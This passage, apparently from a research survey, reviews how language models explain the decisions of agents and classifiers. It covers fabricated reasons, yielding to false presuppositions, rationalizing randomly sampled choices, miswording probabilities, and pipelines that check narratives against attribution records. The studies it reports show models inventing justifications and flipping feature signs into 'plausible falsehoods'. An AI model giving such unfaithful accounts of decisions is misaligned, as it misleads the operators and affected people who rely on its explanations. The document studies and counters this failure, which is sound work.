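- GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024, and newer models might respond differently.

The audit therefore shows that these explainers readily defended bad decisions under a realistic prompt. It doesn't show why, because it didn't separate three possible causes: the missing deciding score, wording that invited a justification, and a possibly random choice by the agent. Experiments that vary one of these at a time reveal more about the causes.

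### Missing quantities and typical behaviour

Models can pass on the real reason for a choice if they have it. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that supply the missing quantities. GPT-4 identified the searching robot's strategy far more often once its prompt contained the decision tree's path. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, found a similar effect with a model's own choices. The two models he tested could later report the reason for a secret choice if the conversation already contained both, but they produced a reason to fit if it contained only a choice made by sampling.

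Nobody has run the corresponding test on the grid agent by adding expected free energy to the prompt. This would be easy because agents of this kind compute the quantity explicitly. *Active Inference* (2026) notes that, unlike neural-network policies, these agents expose their uncertainty and the evaluations of alternatives behind each choice.

Models can give the wrong reasons for an answer even when the prompt contains the information that decided it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was listed first. Models picked up the pattern and favoured the first option, but when asked to explain their answers, they usually gave other reasons.

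A model that explains its own decisions may be unable to report the quantities that determined them, even though those quantities are inside it. *Agentic Large Language Models* also covers work by Song and colleagues (2025), who asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities that the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of profiles with graded attributes. A statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted new ones well, so the choices followed a pattern. But the attribute that a model named as most important did not always match the one that best explained its choice.

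There is also direct evidence that explainers fill gaps with typical behaviour. When GPT-4 was not given the path, it identified every robot in Zhang and colleagues' experiment as a rescuer. GPT-4 Turbo described an agent that acted at random as a player with a poor survival strategy. Explanations of the reoffending classifier became much less accurate once the classifier stopped using the feature people would expect it to use. In all three cases, the errors appeared where the policy or classifier was unusual.

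The cause is less certain. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) gives much the same account as Sarkar, that a model asked for an explanation simply produces probable text. This fits the results above, but it is a conjecture about how models work, based partly on research on people who sincerely give false reasons for their behaviour.

Some evidence suggests that there are limits to what explainers invent. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compares the words models cite to explain how they labelled a text with the words a simple, transparent classifier relies on. Explanations of correct labels mostly cited words that supported the label, while explanations of wrong labels cited many more words that counted against it. A model free to invent anything could have cited only supporting words in both cases. However, the classifier is a separate system,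 so the overlap doesn't show what the language model relied on.

### The request to explain

Someone who asks "Why did the agent lower generation?" assumes that there was a reason, and usually that it was a good one. The best evidence that such assumptions affect answers comes from factual questions. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) wrote five requests for each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. The requests ranged from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim with citations.

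Models agreed with false claims more often when the prompt assumed them more strongly. Models that reasoned step by step before answering failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of false claims across all five versions, and 37 to 70 per cent in the version with the strongest assumption. The researchers read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported a false claim. About 12 per cent contained invented evidence, nearly always where the user had asked for writing that supported the claim. A prompt that asks for a sentence explaining an agent's choice resembles those requests, since it also asks for text supporting something already assumed.

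Models differ greatly in how often they reject false assumptions. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), a GPT model rejected 84 per cent of them, a Llama model 50 per cent and a Mistral model 2.4 per cent.

These experiments concern facts that a model may know from training. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) came closer to testing how models explain decisions. Fifteen models each chose the better of two responses and gave their reasons. Wu then calmly told them that they had preferred the other response and asked what made it stronger. Nine models accepted this swap in at most 1.5 per cent of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33.0 per cent. People missed 91 per cent of swaps in a similar test, but they could no longer see their original choice.

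In one trial, DeepSeek-V3 called response A "unhelpful and repetitive" and chose B. When it was then told that it had preferred A, it praised A as focused and clear and criticized B for introducing a confusing tangent.

Some models resisted the false assumption only because the conversation contained their earlier reasons. When Wu left only the choice in the conversation, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the swap in 51.7 per cent of trials, up from 1.5 per cent. Removing the reasons significantly increased acceptance in four of the fifteen models, while six still caught nearly every swap. Models were also more likely to accept a swap when their original preference was weak. An explainer attached to an agent usually has the same disadvantage as the models without their earlier reasons, because it sees the agent's action but not the reasons for it.

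The wording of a question may also make it easier for a model to admit that it had no reason. In an experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked a model what word came to mind as it read a sentence, replaced its answer with a random word, and then asked whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically replied, correctly, that it was an accident. But when the researchers added a pattern for the random word to the model's internal activity while it was reading the sentence, Claude Opus 4.1 often claimed that it had meant to say the word and made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the random word had no such effect. This suggests that the model was checking the word against a trace of what it had been about to say, and that it invented a reason when the trace was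 false.

Unlike the grid prompt, the question in that experiment included "an accident" as a possible answer. But the experiment had no version that asked only why the model had said the word, so we can't tell how much the wording contributed.

Models' attachment to their own answers doesn't explain why they defended the decisions in the grid results, because another system made those decisions. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model tends to stick with its earlier answer when that answer is visible. This tendency disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to a different model. The model then changed its mind in 33.2 per cent of cases with the answer visible and 31.3 per cent with it hidden.

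The effect of a request's assumptions on answers is therefore well established for factual claims. It is plausible that such assumptions also cause explainers to justify an agent's bad actions, but this is still a conjecture because no experiment has changed only the question.

### Reasons for what chance decided

An explainer could say on one visit that the automated car overtook because progress mattered more than danger, and on the next that it followed because following was safer. Both reasons are based on real terms in the formula, but only the random draw differed between the visits.

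Shkolnikov produced this situation with Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He told each model to choose secretly among ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so the model was in the same state each time and could not have made different choices in different runs. When he later asked for the choice, the answers were spread over the ten options. He then let sampling pick an option and left it in the conversation. The models kept to that option in about 99 per cent of cases and gave reasons for it. Those reasons could not have caused the choice, because the runs differed only in the random draw.

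Sampling can select an answer to which the model gives a lower probability. Shkolnikov gave the models a log with seven warnings and asked whether it recorded more than five. The models nearly always gave "yes" the higher probability. In the minority of cases where the sampling settings left "no" possible, about one in five sampled answers was false.

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) shows how a system can produce reasons for such draws on a large scale. It simulates populations of language-model agents and samples each agent's action separately from the rationale the model writes. Among 92,874 decisions by honest agents whose rationales others could see, the action contradicted the rationale in 27.2 per cent. According to the paper, this is especially likely when the probability is near 0.5. The system discarded the contradicted rationales. It had the model write a new one to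 match the action for 11.0 per cent of all decisions and left another 16.2 per cent without an explanation. Another agent reading one of the new rationales would see a definite reason for an action the model had first argued against.

So there is direct evidence that models give reasons for their own random outcomes. Researchers have not yet tested an explainer that receives another policy's probabilities along with the sampled action. Seeing the probabilities might lead it to mention chance, or it might still justify whatever action it was shown.

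### Reading and wording probabilities

An explainer that does receive probabilities still has to put them into words, which readers then have to turn back into approximate numbers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports human averages of 0.85 for "very likely", 0.59 for "somewhat likely" and 0.12 for "very unlikely". By these figures, the car was "somewhat likely" to overtake (0.55) and "very unlikely" to stop (0.07). An explainer that called overtaking "very likely" would overstate its probability by 30 percentage points.

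In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign numbers to eleven expressions of probability. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and gave most of them similar values. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 per cent for the models and 37 per cent for people. The models also tended to give "unlikely" and "improbable" higher probabilities than people do. In early trials, some models gave higher numbers to less likely events, so the researchers explained the direction of the scale in the final prompts.

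They also gave a model a number, asked for a matching expression, and then asked in a separate query what number the expression stood for. Most models returned roughly the original number, and the most advanced ones did best. A few did no better than chance. Such a model might use sensible-sounding words for a policy's probabilities, but those words would carry almost no information about them.

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested how well nine models describe another system's predictions, as an explainer must. They gave the models 100 sampled probabilities for an event such as a flood. Each model picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. Scores from 0 to 1 measured whether stronger phrases went with higher values, with a penalty for unused phrases.

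GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and the next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. But GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40. The scores didn't rise when the models received the exact likelihood and a measure of certainty instead of having to work them out from the samples. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble choosing the words, not reading the numbers.

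The conclusion fits the smaller models' errors on likelihood better than it fits the certainty scores. The predictions in the test were all fairly certain, with standard deviations of at most about 7 percentage points, so the phrase "completely uncertain" hardly fit any of them. Yet a model lost points for never using it. A model that used only two of the seven phrases could not score above about 0.53, however well it ordered them. When the researchers measured certainty by the variance of the predictions instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

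Misreading is thus a demonstrated cause, but how much it matters depends on the model and the quantity. A strong model can describe a single probability accurately. The grid agent's decisions also depended on quantities such as how uncertain its belief was and how close its actions' scores were, and tests give less reason to think models can describe these accurately.

### Remedies that add to the record

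Raval and colleagues suggest several changes to the grid explainer but tested none of them. Three would give it more to base its explanations on:

- a second estimate of demand from an independent source, such as the grid operator, with an instruction to report any divergence
- the readings and beliefs from several recent hours, so that a persistent discrepancy could show up
- the agent's next-best action, with an instruction to compare it with the chosen one.

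The first two would help an explainer detect a false reading, but they would do little for the wrong actions because they add nothing about how the agent chose. The third comes closest to supplying the quantities that decided the choice, but only if the prompt also includes the expected free energy of both actions. Without those scores, the prompt would show which action came second but not by how much or why, and the explainer could invent a reason for the comparison as easily as for the original choice.

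Raval and colleagues would test this comparison first. They also propose measuring how often a remedy makes the explainer flag correct actions as mistakes, because an explainer that flagged every action would catch every mistake but be useless to grid operators.

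## Turning a term-by-term breakdown into prose and checking it

An explainer that receives the exact terms behind an action can still drop a minus sign or name the wrong term as the main reason. But if the terms are on record, a program can find such errors by comparing the text with the numbers. Most such experiments use classifiers, which sort cases into groups such as good and bad credit risks, because standard software can break a classifier's prediction into one number per input feature. The same approach works for the terms behind a policy's action probabilities.

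### A grounded pipeline

A grounded pipeline leaves the arithmetic to ordinary software and uses the language model only for writing. It has five steps:

1. Software computes the action probabilities and their terms from the policy's formula.
2. The software passes them to the explainer as a structured record, with a label for every entry.
3. The explainer writes the text and names the entry that each claim rests on.
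4. A program compares each claim with its entry.
5. If a claim fails, the explainer rewrites it, or the system discards the text and shows the reader the record.

For the car that overtook the lorry, the record might look like this:

| Label | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Probability of overtaking | 0.55 |
| P2 | Probability of following | 0.37 |
| P3 | Probability of stopping | 0.07 |
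| T1 | Progress term, overtaking over following | +3.6 |
| T2 | Safety term, overtaking over following | −2.6 |
| T3 | Energy term, overtaking over following | −0.6 |
| T4 | Total log-odds, overtaking over following | +0.4 |
| C1 | How the car chose | Random draw using P1 to P3 |

The last entry is easy to forget, and the explainers of the German grid agent had nothing like it.

A claim can carry the right label and still be false. For example, an explainer can write "safety favoured overtaking" and correctly cite T2, which shows the opposite. The program therefore has to check what each sentence asserts as well as which entry it cites. One way to make this possible is to have the explainer fill in a form for each claim, giving the entry, the direction and the number. The form is easy to check but may not match the sentence. The other way is to have a second language model extract the claims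 from the finished text, but that model can also make mistakes.

### Six checks on one narrative

Suppose the explainer writes the following text, which is short and clear but fails all six checks: "Overtaking was almost certain. The main reason was safety, which favoured overtaking over following by 2.6. Progress added another 3.0, for a total advantage of 5.6."

| Check | What the program compares | Result |
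|---|---|---|
| Sign | The direction of each term | Safety counts against overtaking |
| Rank | The order of the terms by size | Progress is larger than safety |
| Value | Each number | The progress term is 3.6, not 3.0 |
| Sum | The stated total | The total is 0.4, not 5.6 |
| Omission | The terms that the text leaves out | Energy is missing |
| Confidence | Words for likelihood and the probability | 0.55 is far from "almost certain" |

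The figure of 3.0 for progress comes from the policy's data, but it is the progress part of overtaking's action value, and the sentence is about the difference in log-odds between overtaking and following. A program that only searched the data for a matching number would accept it, so the value check has to compare the number with the entry that the claim cites. The narrative's figures are also consistent with each other, since 2.6 and 3.0 add up to 5.6, so the sum check has to use the recorded total.

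The rank check should accept ties, as Gross and Spieker's grader does. The confidence check needs a list that gives a range of probabilities for each phrase, and designers can base these ranges on how people use the phrases.

The omission check needs a rule for which terms are large enough to matter. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for explaining clinical predictions, adds up the sizes of all the attributions and measures what share of that sum a narrative covers. Its narratives covered 94 per cent. When terms largely cancel, it is better to compare the omitted terms with the total log-odds than with the sum of all the terms' sizes. For example, a narrative about the car that mentioned only progress and safety would cover 6.2 out of 6.8, or 91 per cent, by *NEURON*'s measure. But the omitted energy term is larger in size than the total log-odds of 0.4, and a reader who added up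 the other two terms would get 1.0.

The following version would pass. "The car was more likely to overtake (0.55) than to follow (0.37), and the random draw selected overtaking. Progress favoured overtaking. Safety and, to a lesser extent, energy counted against it, but together they did not quite outweigh progress." This version leaves out log-odds, which few passengers would understand, but the program can still check the signs, the ranking and the direction of the total.

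### Errors in narratives about classifiers

The sign, rank and value checks come from *How good is my story?* by Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024). They explained three classifiers with SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide a prediction among the input features. The classifiers predicted which football team would have the man of the match, whether a borrower was a good credit risk and whether a student would pass. For each of 60 cases, a language model received a table of the four most important features, with each feature's attribution, value and average value, and wrote about ten sentences. GPT-4o then extracted each feature's rank, sign and value from the text, and a program compared them with the table.

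The models got between 96 and nearly 100 per cent of the signs right, and between 82 and 98 per cent of the ranks. Swapping two features counts as two rank errors, which makes the rank scores look somewhat worse. Narratives written by members of the research team scored similarly, with about 97 per cent of signs and 94 to 97 per cent of ranks correct. Some apparent errors by both people and models came from wording too vague to show a feature's rank or direction.

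In a second experiment, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the order of the features in the table and flipped every sign. The table might now indicate that scoring five goals made a team less likely to have the man of the match. If the models had followed the altered tables as closely as the real ones, at most about 4 per cent of the signs in their narratives would have matched the original table. Instead, 15 to 31 per cent did, because the models had replaced implausible signs with plausible ones. In the student data, they did this most often for past class failures, where it is hard to explain why failing more classes would help.

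Real tables contain surprising signs too. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested five models on the cases of 400 people with unfavourable decisions: borrowers in 1970s Germany, employees in Saudi Arabia, school students in Portugal and applicants to law schools. Each prompt contained the three features with the largest SHAP values. Grok 4.20 extracted the claims from the models' narratives. The table gives the percentages of claims that were correct and the share of the three features that the narratives mentioned.

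| Model | Sign | Rank | Value | Features mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 98.9 | 99.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Mistral Large | 89.7 | 80.5 | 95.0 | 99.6 |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2 | 72.8 | 92.9 | 94.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2 | 72.5 | 95.5 | 97.0 |

The models mostly copied the numbers correctly but were much worse at stating the direction of each feature's effect. GPT-4o mini got the direction wrong for nearly one feature per narrative. The researchers checked 100 extractions by hand and found errors in six, only one of which involved a sign, so extraction errors cannot explain differences this large.

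In 86 per cent of the sign errors, the model presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these errors "plausible falsehoods". For example, having worked for one to five years lowered the classifier's predicted probability of leaving the company for every employee in the sample with that much experience. GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. More of the women than the men in the sample had this level of experience, so GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37 per cent of women, compared with 70 per cent of men.

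The Portuguese data show how an incomplete record can lead models to invent reasons. The classifier assigned students to remedial classes if their predicted risk of failing exceeded a threshold of only 10 per cent. For a third of these students, all three listed features had lowered the risk. A true explanation would have been that they had not lowered it enough. Instead, Ministral 14B and Mistral Large described favourable features as problems, for example by telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". The prompt included the predicted risk and the threshold, but not the risk that SHAP starts from or the combined effect of the other features, which were the reason for the decision.

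An explainer is in the same position whenever a policy that samples its actions draws an unlikely one, as when the car stops. The explainer can give a true explanation only if the record includes both the total and the entry about chance.

Some narratives also gave reasons based on information the classifier never received. The prompts stated that the classifier had not used the students' health, but some of them included it as background. When these prompts described a student's health as bad, GPT-4o mini mentioned it in 44 per cent of narratives, and nearly half of its remarks about health presented it as affecting the result. A program can easily catch this error because health has no entry in the breakdown.

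### Rejecting and rewriting

In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o as both a Narrator, which writes a narrative from a SHAP explanation, and a Grader, which scores it for accuracy, completeness, style and length. They proposed rejecting bad narratives and showing the reader the ordinary graph of attributions instead. Writing and grading cost about 0.4 US cents per narrative.

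The Grader is a language model that judges the whole text, unlike a program that compares entries. On 50 narratives that people had labelled, it caught 15 of the 16 inaccurate ones and passed 33 of the 34 accurate ones. These results probably overstate its accuracy, because Zytek and colleagues had adjusted its instructions on the same 50 narratives until it agreed with the labels.

The Grader did worse on new material. With the two best-scoring versions of the system, it marked every narrative inaccurate in one of two sets about computer files that might contain malware, probably because these narratives used phrases such as "the larger file size" and the Grader had no information about typical sizes. It also rejected a correct statement that a mushroom's broad gills and lack of odour made it more likely to be poisonous. Both attributions were positive, so a simple sign check would have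 passed the statement. Zytek and colleagues speculate that GPT-4o was being cautious because a mistake about poisonous mushrooms could be dangerous.

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, instead return failed narratives to the writer. A language model extracts the claims, a program compares them with the SHAP table, and the writer receives the errors and revises the narrative. In the simplest version, the feedback only identifies the error, such as a wrong sign for a feature, although the writer still has the table. A second version adds the correction. In a third, a language model also suggests changes to make the text more coherent.

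The experiment started with 100 narratives by DeepSeek-V3, about 30 of which contained errors. The table shows how many narratives the checker still marked as unfaithful after two rewrites. In each row, one model did all the writing, extracting and advising.

| Model | Error reported | Error and correction | Coherence advice added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 25 |
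| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 21 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 28 |

Three of the models needed the corrections. Claude and GPT-5 could find the right entry themselves, and without specific instructions they were freer to reword a confusing passage. Advice about coherence was harmful for every model. Some of it suggested grouping related features, which changed their apparent order of importance, or reversing a feature's influence to match common sense. If a pipeline includes a style editor, the checks should therefore run again after the editor's last change.

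The fall from 30 to 3 overstates the method's benefit. The starting narratives were the worst of four sets and came from another model, so a stronger model might have improved them without any feedback. The checker that guided the rewriting also produced the counts, so an error it missed would neither trigger a rewrite nor appear in the final count. He and Martens expected few such misses because Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had tested their extractor on 60 narratives written from shuffled tables, and its output had led to an error report for all 60. But a shuffled table usually produces several errors, and catching one was enough, so the test is little evidence that the extractor would catch a single wrong sign.

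Their value check also accepts a feature without a stated number as correct, so a writer can pass it by changing "five past failures" to "many past failures". If explanations have to pass this check, they should also be required to keep the numbers that matter, because otherwise the pipeline will reward vagueness.

False alarms were more visible. He and Martens read the narratives that had failed and found that many were arguably faithful. The extractor had trouble ranking features when the text called one effect "slight" and the next "minor". Having five different models extract the claims and vote reduced Claude's remaining failures from three to one, but it raised DeepSeek's from five to nine in the version with corrections, because DeepSeek was the best extractor and the others outvoted it. It may be simpler to have the writer state ranks explicitly, as Claude did when it called a team's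 ball possession "the second most impactful factor".

### Reward terms and search scores

Explainers have put reward decompositions into words in a similar way. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) presents an object-picking robot whose action values have separate components. The shape component explains why the robot correctly picked a blue cube. The paper shows how fixed templates can turn such a breakdown into text, and how a language model can use the breakdown to give free-form answers to a person's questions. These are demonstrations and don't provide an error rate to compare with those for classifiers.

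*TalkToAgent*, which explains the controller of the water tanks, also uses a language model to split the reward function into components. This saves work, but it makes the first step of the pipeline depend on the language model. If the model left out a penalty when it rewrote the code, every later sentence could agree with the record and still be wrong about the controller. Checking that the component scores add up to the original reward at every time step would catch the omission.

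In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) had language models explain agents that balance a pole on a cart or land a simulated spacecraft. The prompt contained the state, the action and an attribution for each state feature, computed with integrated gradients. The researchers scored the explanations for soundness (logical consistency) and for fidelity to the attributions. When the models only reasoned step by step before answering, they often made reasoning errors.

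Belouadah and colleagues then had a language model criticize each draft, revise it and score the result, using Monte Carlo tree search to decide which draft to develop next. For the larger models, this raised soundness by 23 per cent and fidelity by 17 per cent on average. The score that guided the search included a bonus for fluency. The results of He and Martens are a reason to test whether that bonus reduces fidelity.

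The search in that system looks for a better text and is unrelated to how the agent chose its action. For agents that plan by search, the record would contain the planner's own statistics. The evidence here is thin and comes from tests by An and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues. A value check should catch conflicting risk figures like those in Lu and colleagues' printed example. The record should also include the statistic the planner uses to choose. If the planner takes the action it has simulated most often, the explainer needs the simulation counts as well as the average outcomes.

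### Fixed templates

A template is text with blanks that a program fills in from the record. One for the car could read: "The policy gave [action] a probability of [number]. Compared with [alternative], [term] favoured it most and [term] counted most against it." For the overtaking decision, this would produce a true statement about progress and safety. The text can contain a made-up number or a flipped sign only if the programmer has made a mistake, which would recur in every explanation, so someone is likely to notice it.

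Templates add little explanation to what is already in the record. A template can't explain to a passenger what the energy term covers or connect two related terms, and it works only for questions the programmer foresaw. It also produces tedious text when the record is long. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the rescue robots, people found GPT-4's prose more helpful than a template that listed the same conditions.

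It is less certain that prose conveys more information than the numbers. *NEURON* reports a score of 0.79 for its narratives on a measure of sense-making, compared with 0.27 for the SHAP values. But in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two language models predicted how a change would affect a model's output, and they were right 57.9 per cent of the time with the SHAP values and a narrative, and 53.3 per cent with the SHAP values alone. The difference was not significant. Narratives could still help human readers, because language models may read tables more easily than people do.

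A template can also mislead by omission. One that reported only the strongest term in an action's favour would attribute every stop by the car to safety and leave out the role of chance. A template's design therefore needs the omission and confidence checks as much as a language model's text does.

The methods could be combined, with the language model writing the sentences and a program inserting the numbers. This would prevent copying errors, but Van den Bulck and colleagues' results suggest that those are the least common kind. The program would help more if it also ordered the terms and inserted the words that give each term's direction, such as "favoured" or "counted against". The language model would then only connect the statements and explain what each term means.

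### Errors that pass every check

Suppose the explainer writes that progress favoured overtaking "because the passengers were in a hurry". The sign is right, but the record contains no information about the passengers. The six checks cover only claims about the terms, so they miss an invented motive attached to a correct term.

Such additions are common because designers ask for them. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues told their models to suggest why each feature might have had its effect, since this makes a narrative more interesting than a list. In one example, a high number of fouls is said to lower a team's chances because football fans generally don't appreciate aggressive play. This may be true of football, but the SHAP table contains no evidence that it has anything to do with the classifier.

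They tried to detect unreasonable additions using *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable text is under a language model. When they altered 47 such statements by hand to make them unreasonable, perplexity rose for all but five. But the method failed on narratives that models had written from tables with flipped signs, where perplexity fell for some models. The models had given plausible reasons for implausible effects, so their sentences looked normal. He and Martens also got uninformative results from the method. Even a perfect test of this kind would measure only plausibility, so it would miss invented motives that are plausible.

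The third step of the pipeline is stricter. If every claim has to name an entry, the program can reject the remark about the passengers because no entry supports it, but the text would then be much closer to a template. Designers could recover some of the lost content by adding documentation to the record, such as a note that the progress reward exists to shorten journeys. The explainer could then cite this as the reward's purpose, but not as something the car wanted.

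An explanation can also match every entry in a record that describes the policy incorrectly. The experiments on classifiers test only whether the text matches the SHAP table, not whether the table is right. A correct sum doesn't show that the table is right, because SHAP values add up correctly whichever baseline the designer chose.

The same problem can arise with reward terms, as it did with the gold component of the agent that walked into a wall. The false explanation "It was going to collect more gold by moving right" would pass the sign, rank and value checks. Recomputing the agent's choice from its components can reveal a wrong temperature or a missing term, but not a component whose name or meaning is wrong. Someone has to run the policy to see whether the agent collects the gold.

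## Whether better prompting reduces fabrication

Checks find errors after an explainer has written its text. Preventing the errors would be better, and the easiest thing for a designer to change is the prompt. But "better prompting" can mean three different changes. For the car that overtook the lorry, a designer could add:

- an instruction, such as "use only the supplied numbers"
- background, such as a guide to how the simulator works
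- evidence about the policy, such as the safety term of −2.6.

Adding new evidence to the prompt can greatly reduce fabrication, as it did when Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the decision tree's path. Instructions and background contain no information about why a particular policy acted as it did, so at best they help the explainer use the evidence it already has or report that the evidence is insufficient.

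### Adding documentation

Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, tested how background in the prompt affects language models' explanations of why agents failed. They collected 47 failures in Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with holes, and 44 in Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a simulated spacecraft. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 11B each explained every failure twice, once from a short prompt and once from a long one.

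The short Frozen Lake prompt contained the last move and the map before and after it. The short Lunar Lander prompt contained the states, actions and rewards of the last 50 steps. The long prompts added each environment's official documentation.

GPT-5 scored the 546 explanations on six measures, and those from the short prompts scored higher on all of them. The advantage was mostly in conciseness and in following the prompt's instructions. Because the prompts asked for a short and precise analysis, a long answer could lose points on both. The differences in correctness were small and varied by model. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were more often correct without the documentation, while Llama 3.2, the smallest model, had a higher median score with it.

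These results are a good reason not to paste documentation into the prompt, but they are weak evidence about fabrication, since a long explanation can be entirely true. The documentation may also have contained little that was new to the models. Both games are standard examples in reinforcement learning, and the short prompts named them, so the models could probably recall the rules from training. Documentation for a company's own controller might make more difference.

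GPT-5 scored all the explanations, including its own, and language models may favour their own writing. This bias matters more when comparing GPT-5 with the other models than when comparing two prompts given to the same model. One author read all the explanations and found the scores mostly reliable, but Suntharamoorthy and colleagues call this a plausibility check because no second person rated the explanations.

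The questions were also about failures rather than the policy's choices. In the sample prompt for Frozen Lake, the agent is immediately to the left of a hole and moves right into it. "It failed because it moved into a hole" is correct but doesn't explain why the policy chose to move right. The agents were deep Q-networks, which compute a value for every action, so the prompts could have included the values of moving right and of the alternatives, but they didn't.

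### Hiding or removing background

Suntharamoorthy and colleagues also tested whether the models' explanations relied on information about Lunar Lander from training. They removed the game's name from the short prompt and reversed the representation of the spacecraft's state. If the explanations had mostly repeated general information about the game, these changes should have made them much worse.

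Overall quality stayed about the same or improved slightly. Explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became more concise and scored at least as high for helpfulness, but they scored lower for correctness. DeepSeek-R1 improved on every measure, including correctness. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 had relied on memory, while DeepSeek-R1 relied more on the recorded steps. They add that the differences were modest and that their disguise may not have fully hidden the game.

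Even a perfect disguise would not show that memory causes fabrication. The disguised game still worked the same way, so anything a model correctly remembered about Lunar Lander was still true of it. A model that no longer recognizes the game may make more mistakes because it knows less. A better test would keep the name and change the rules, for example by reversing the direction in which each engine pushes, so that an explanation from memory would be wrong. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues did something similar with classifiers. They flipped the signs in the table of attributions, and the models restored some of the original signs.

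Removing background information from the prompt can work better than telling a model to ignore it. Van den Bulck and colleagues told GPT-4o mini that the classifier did not use students' health, but the model still often mentioned poor health. When they left health out of the prompt, these mentions almost disappeared.

However, GPT-4o mini made one kind of error more often when the prompt left out attributes such as gender and age. In the data on employees in Saudi Arabia, it sometimes replaced a person's details with those typical of employees who had received a favourable decision. For example, it told people with outside job offers that they had received few. It made this kind of error in 20 of 38 cases without the attributes, compared with 6 of 38 with them. There is no obvious reason why leaving out someone's age should lead a model to misreport their job offers. Designers therefore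 need to measure errors again after every change to a prompt, including changes that look harmless.

### Step-by-step prompts and repeated revision

The experiment by Belouadah and colleagues shows how much explanations can vary when the evidence stays the same. All their prompts included the state, the action and attributions from the policy. They compared three ways of using this information:

- *Step-by-step prompting* added the rules of the environment and a common mistake to avoid. It told the model to work through the state and attributions, explain the action, and check its explanation against both the attributions and the rules.
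- *Tree search* started from the same prompt. Over four rounds, the model criticized a draft, rewrote it and scored the result.
- *Fine-tuning* trained the model on 500 examples per environment. The trained model then received only the state, the action and the attributions.

The researchers scored explanations of 15 states in each environment and averaged the results over three runs. They rated soundness (correct reasoning about the environment and the agent's goal) and fidelity to the attributions separately, each from 0 to 2. The table gives the Lunar Lander scores, with soundness first and fidelity second.

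| Model | Step by step | Tree search | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.00 / 2.00 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.93 / 1.93 | 2.00 / 2.00 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 / 1.51 | 1.90 / 1.87 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.39 / 1.36 | 1.57 / 1.51 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 / 1.02 | 1.84 / 1.69 | 1.75 / 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 / 0.72 | 1.22 / 1.18 | 1.81 / 1.72 |
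| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 / 0.48 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.90 / 1.81 |

Balancing a pole on a cart was easier to explain. With step-by-step prompting, soundness ranged from 1.09 for Llama 3.1 8B to a perfect 2.00 for o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1. All three fine-tuned models also scored 2.00.

The step-by-step prompt told every model to follow the attributions, but only o1-preview produced perfect explanations with it, and those from the two smaller Llama models were mostly unsound. Such an instruction is not enough for a weak model. The experiment doesn't show whether the instruction helped at all, because every step-by-step prompt contained it.

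Tree search improved the explanations by giving the models more attempts and selecting among the results, not by giving them new evidence about the policy. The selection seems to have mattered most. Soundness in Lunar Lander rose from 1.22 to 1.90 when DeepSeek-R1 scored the drafts for Llama 3.1 70B, but only to 1.27 when DeepSeek-R1 criticized the drafts without scoring them, probably because Llama still chose which one to keep. DeepSeek-R1's own explanations reached 1.93 with step-by-step prompting, so it would be simpler to have DeepSeek-R1 write them.

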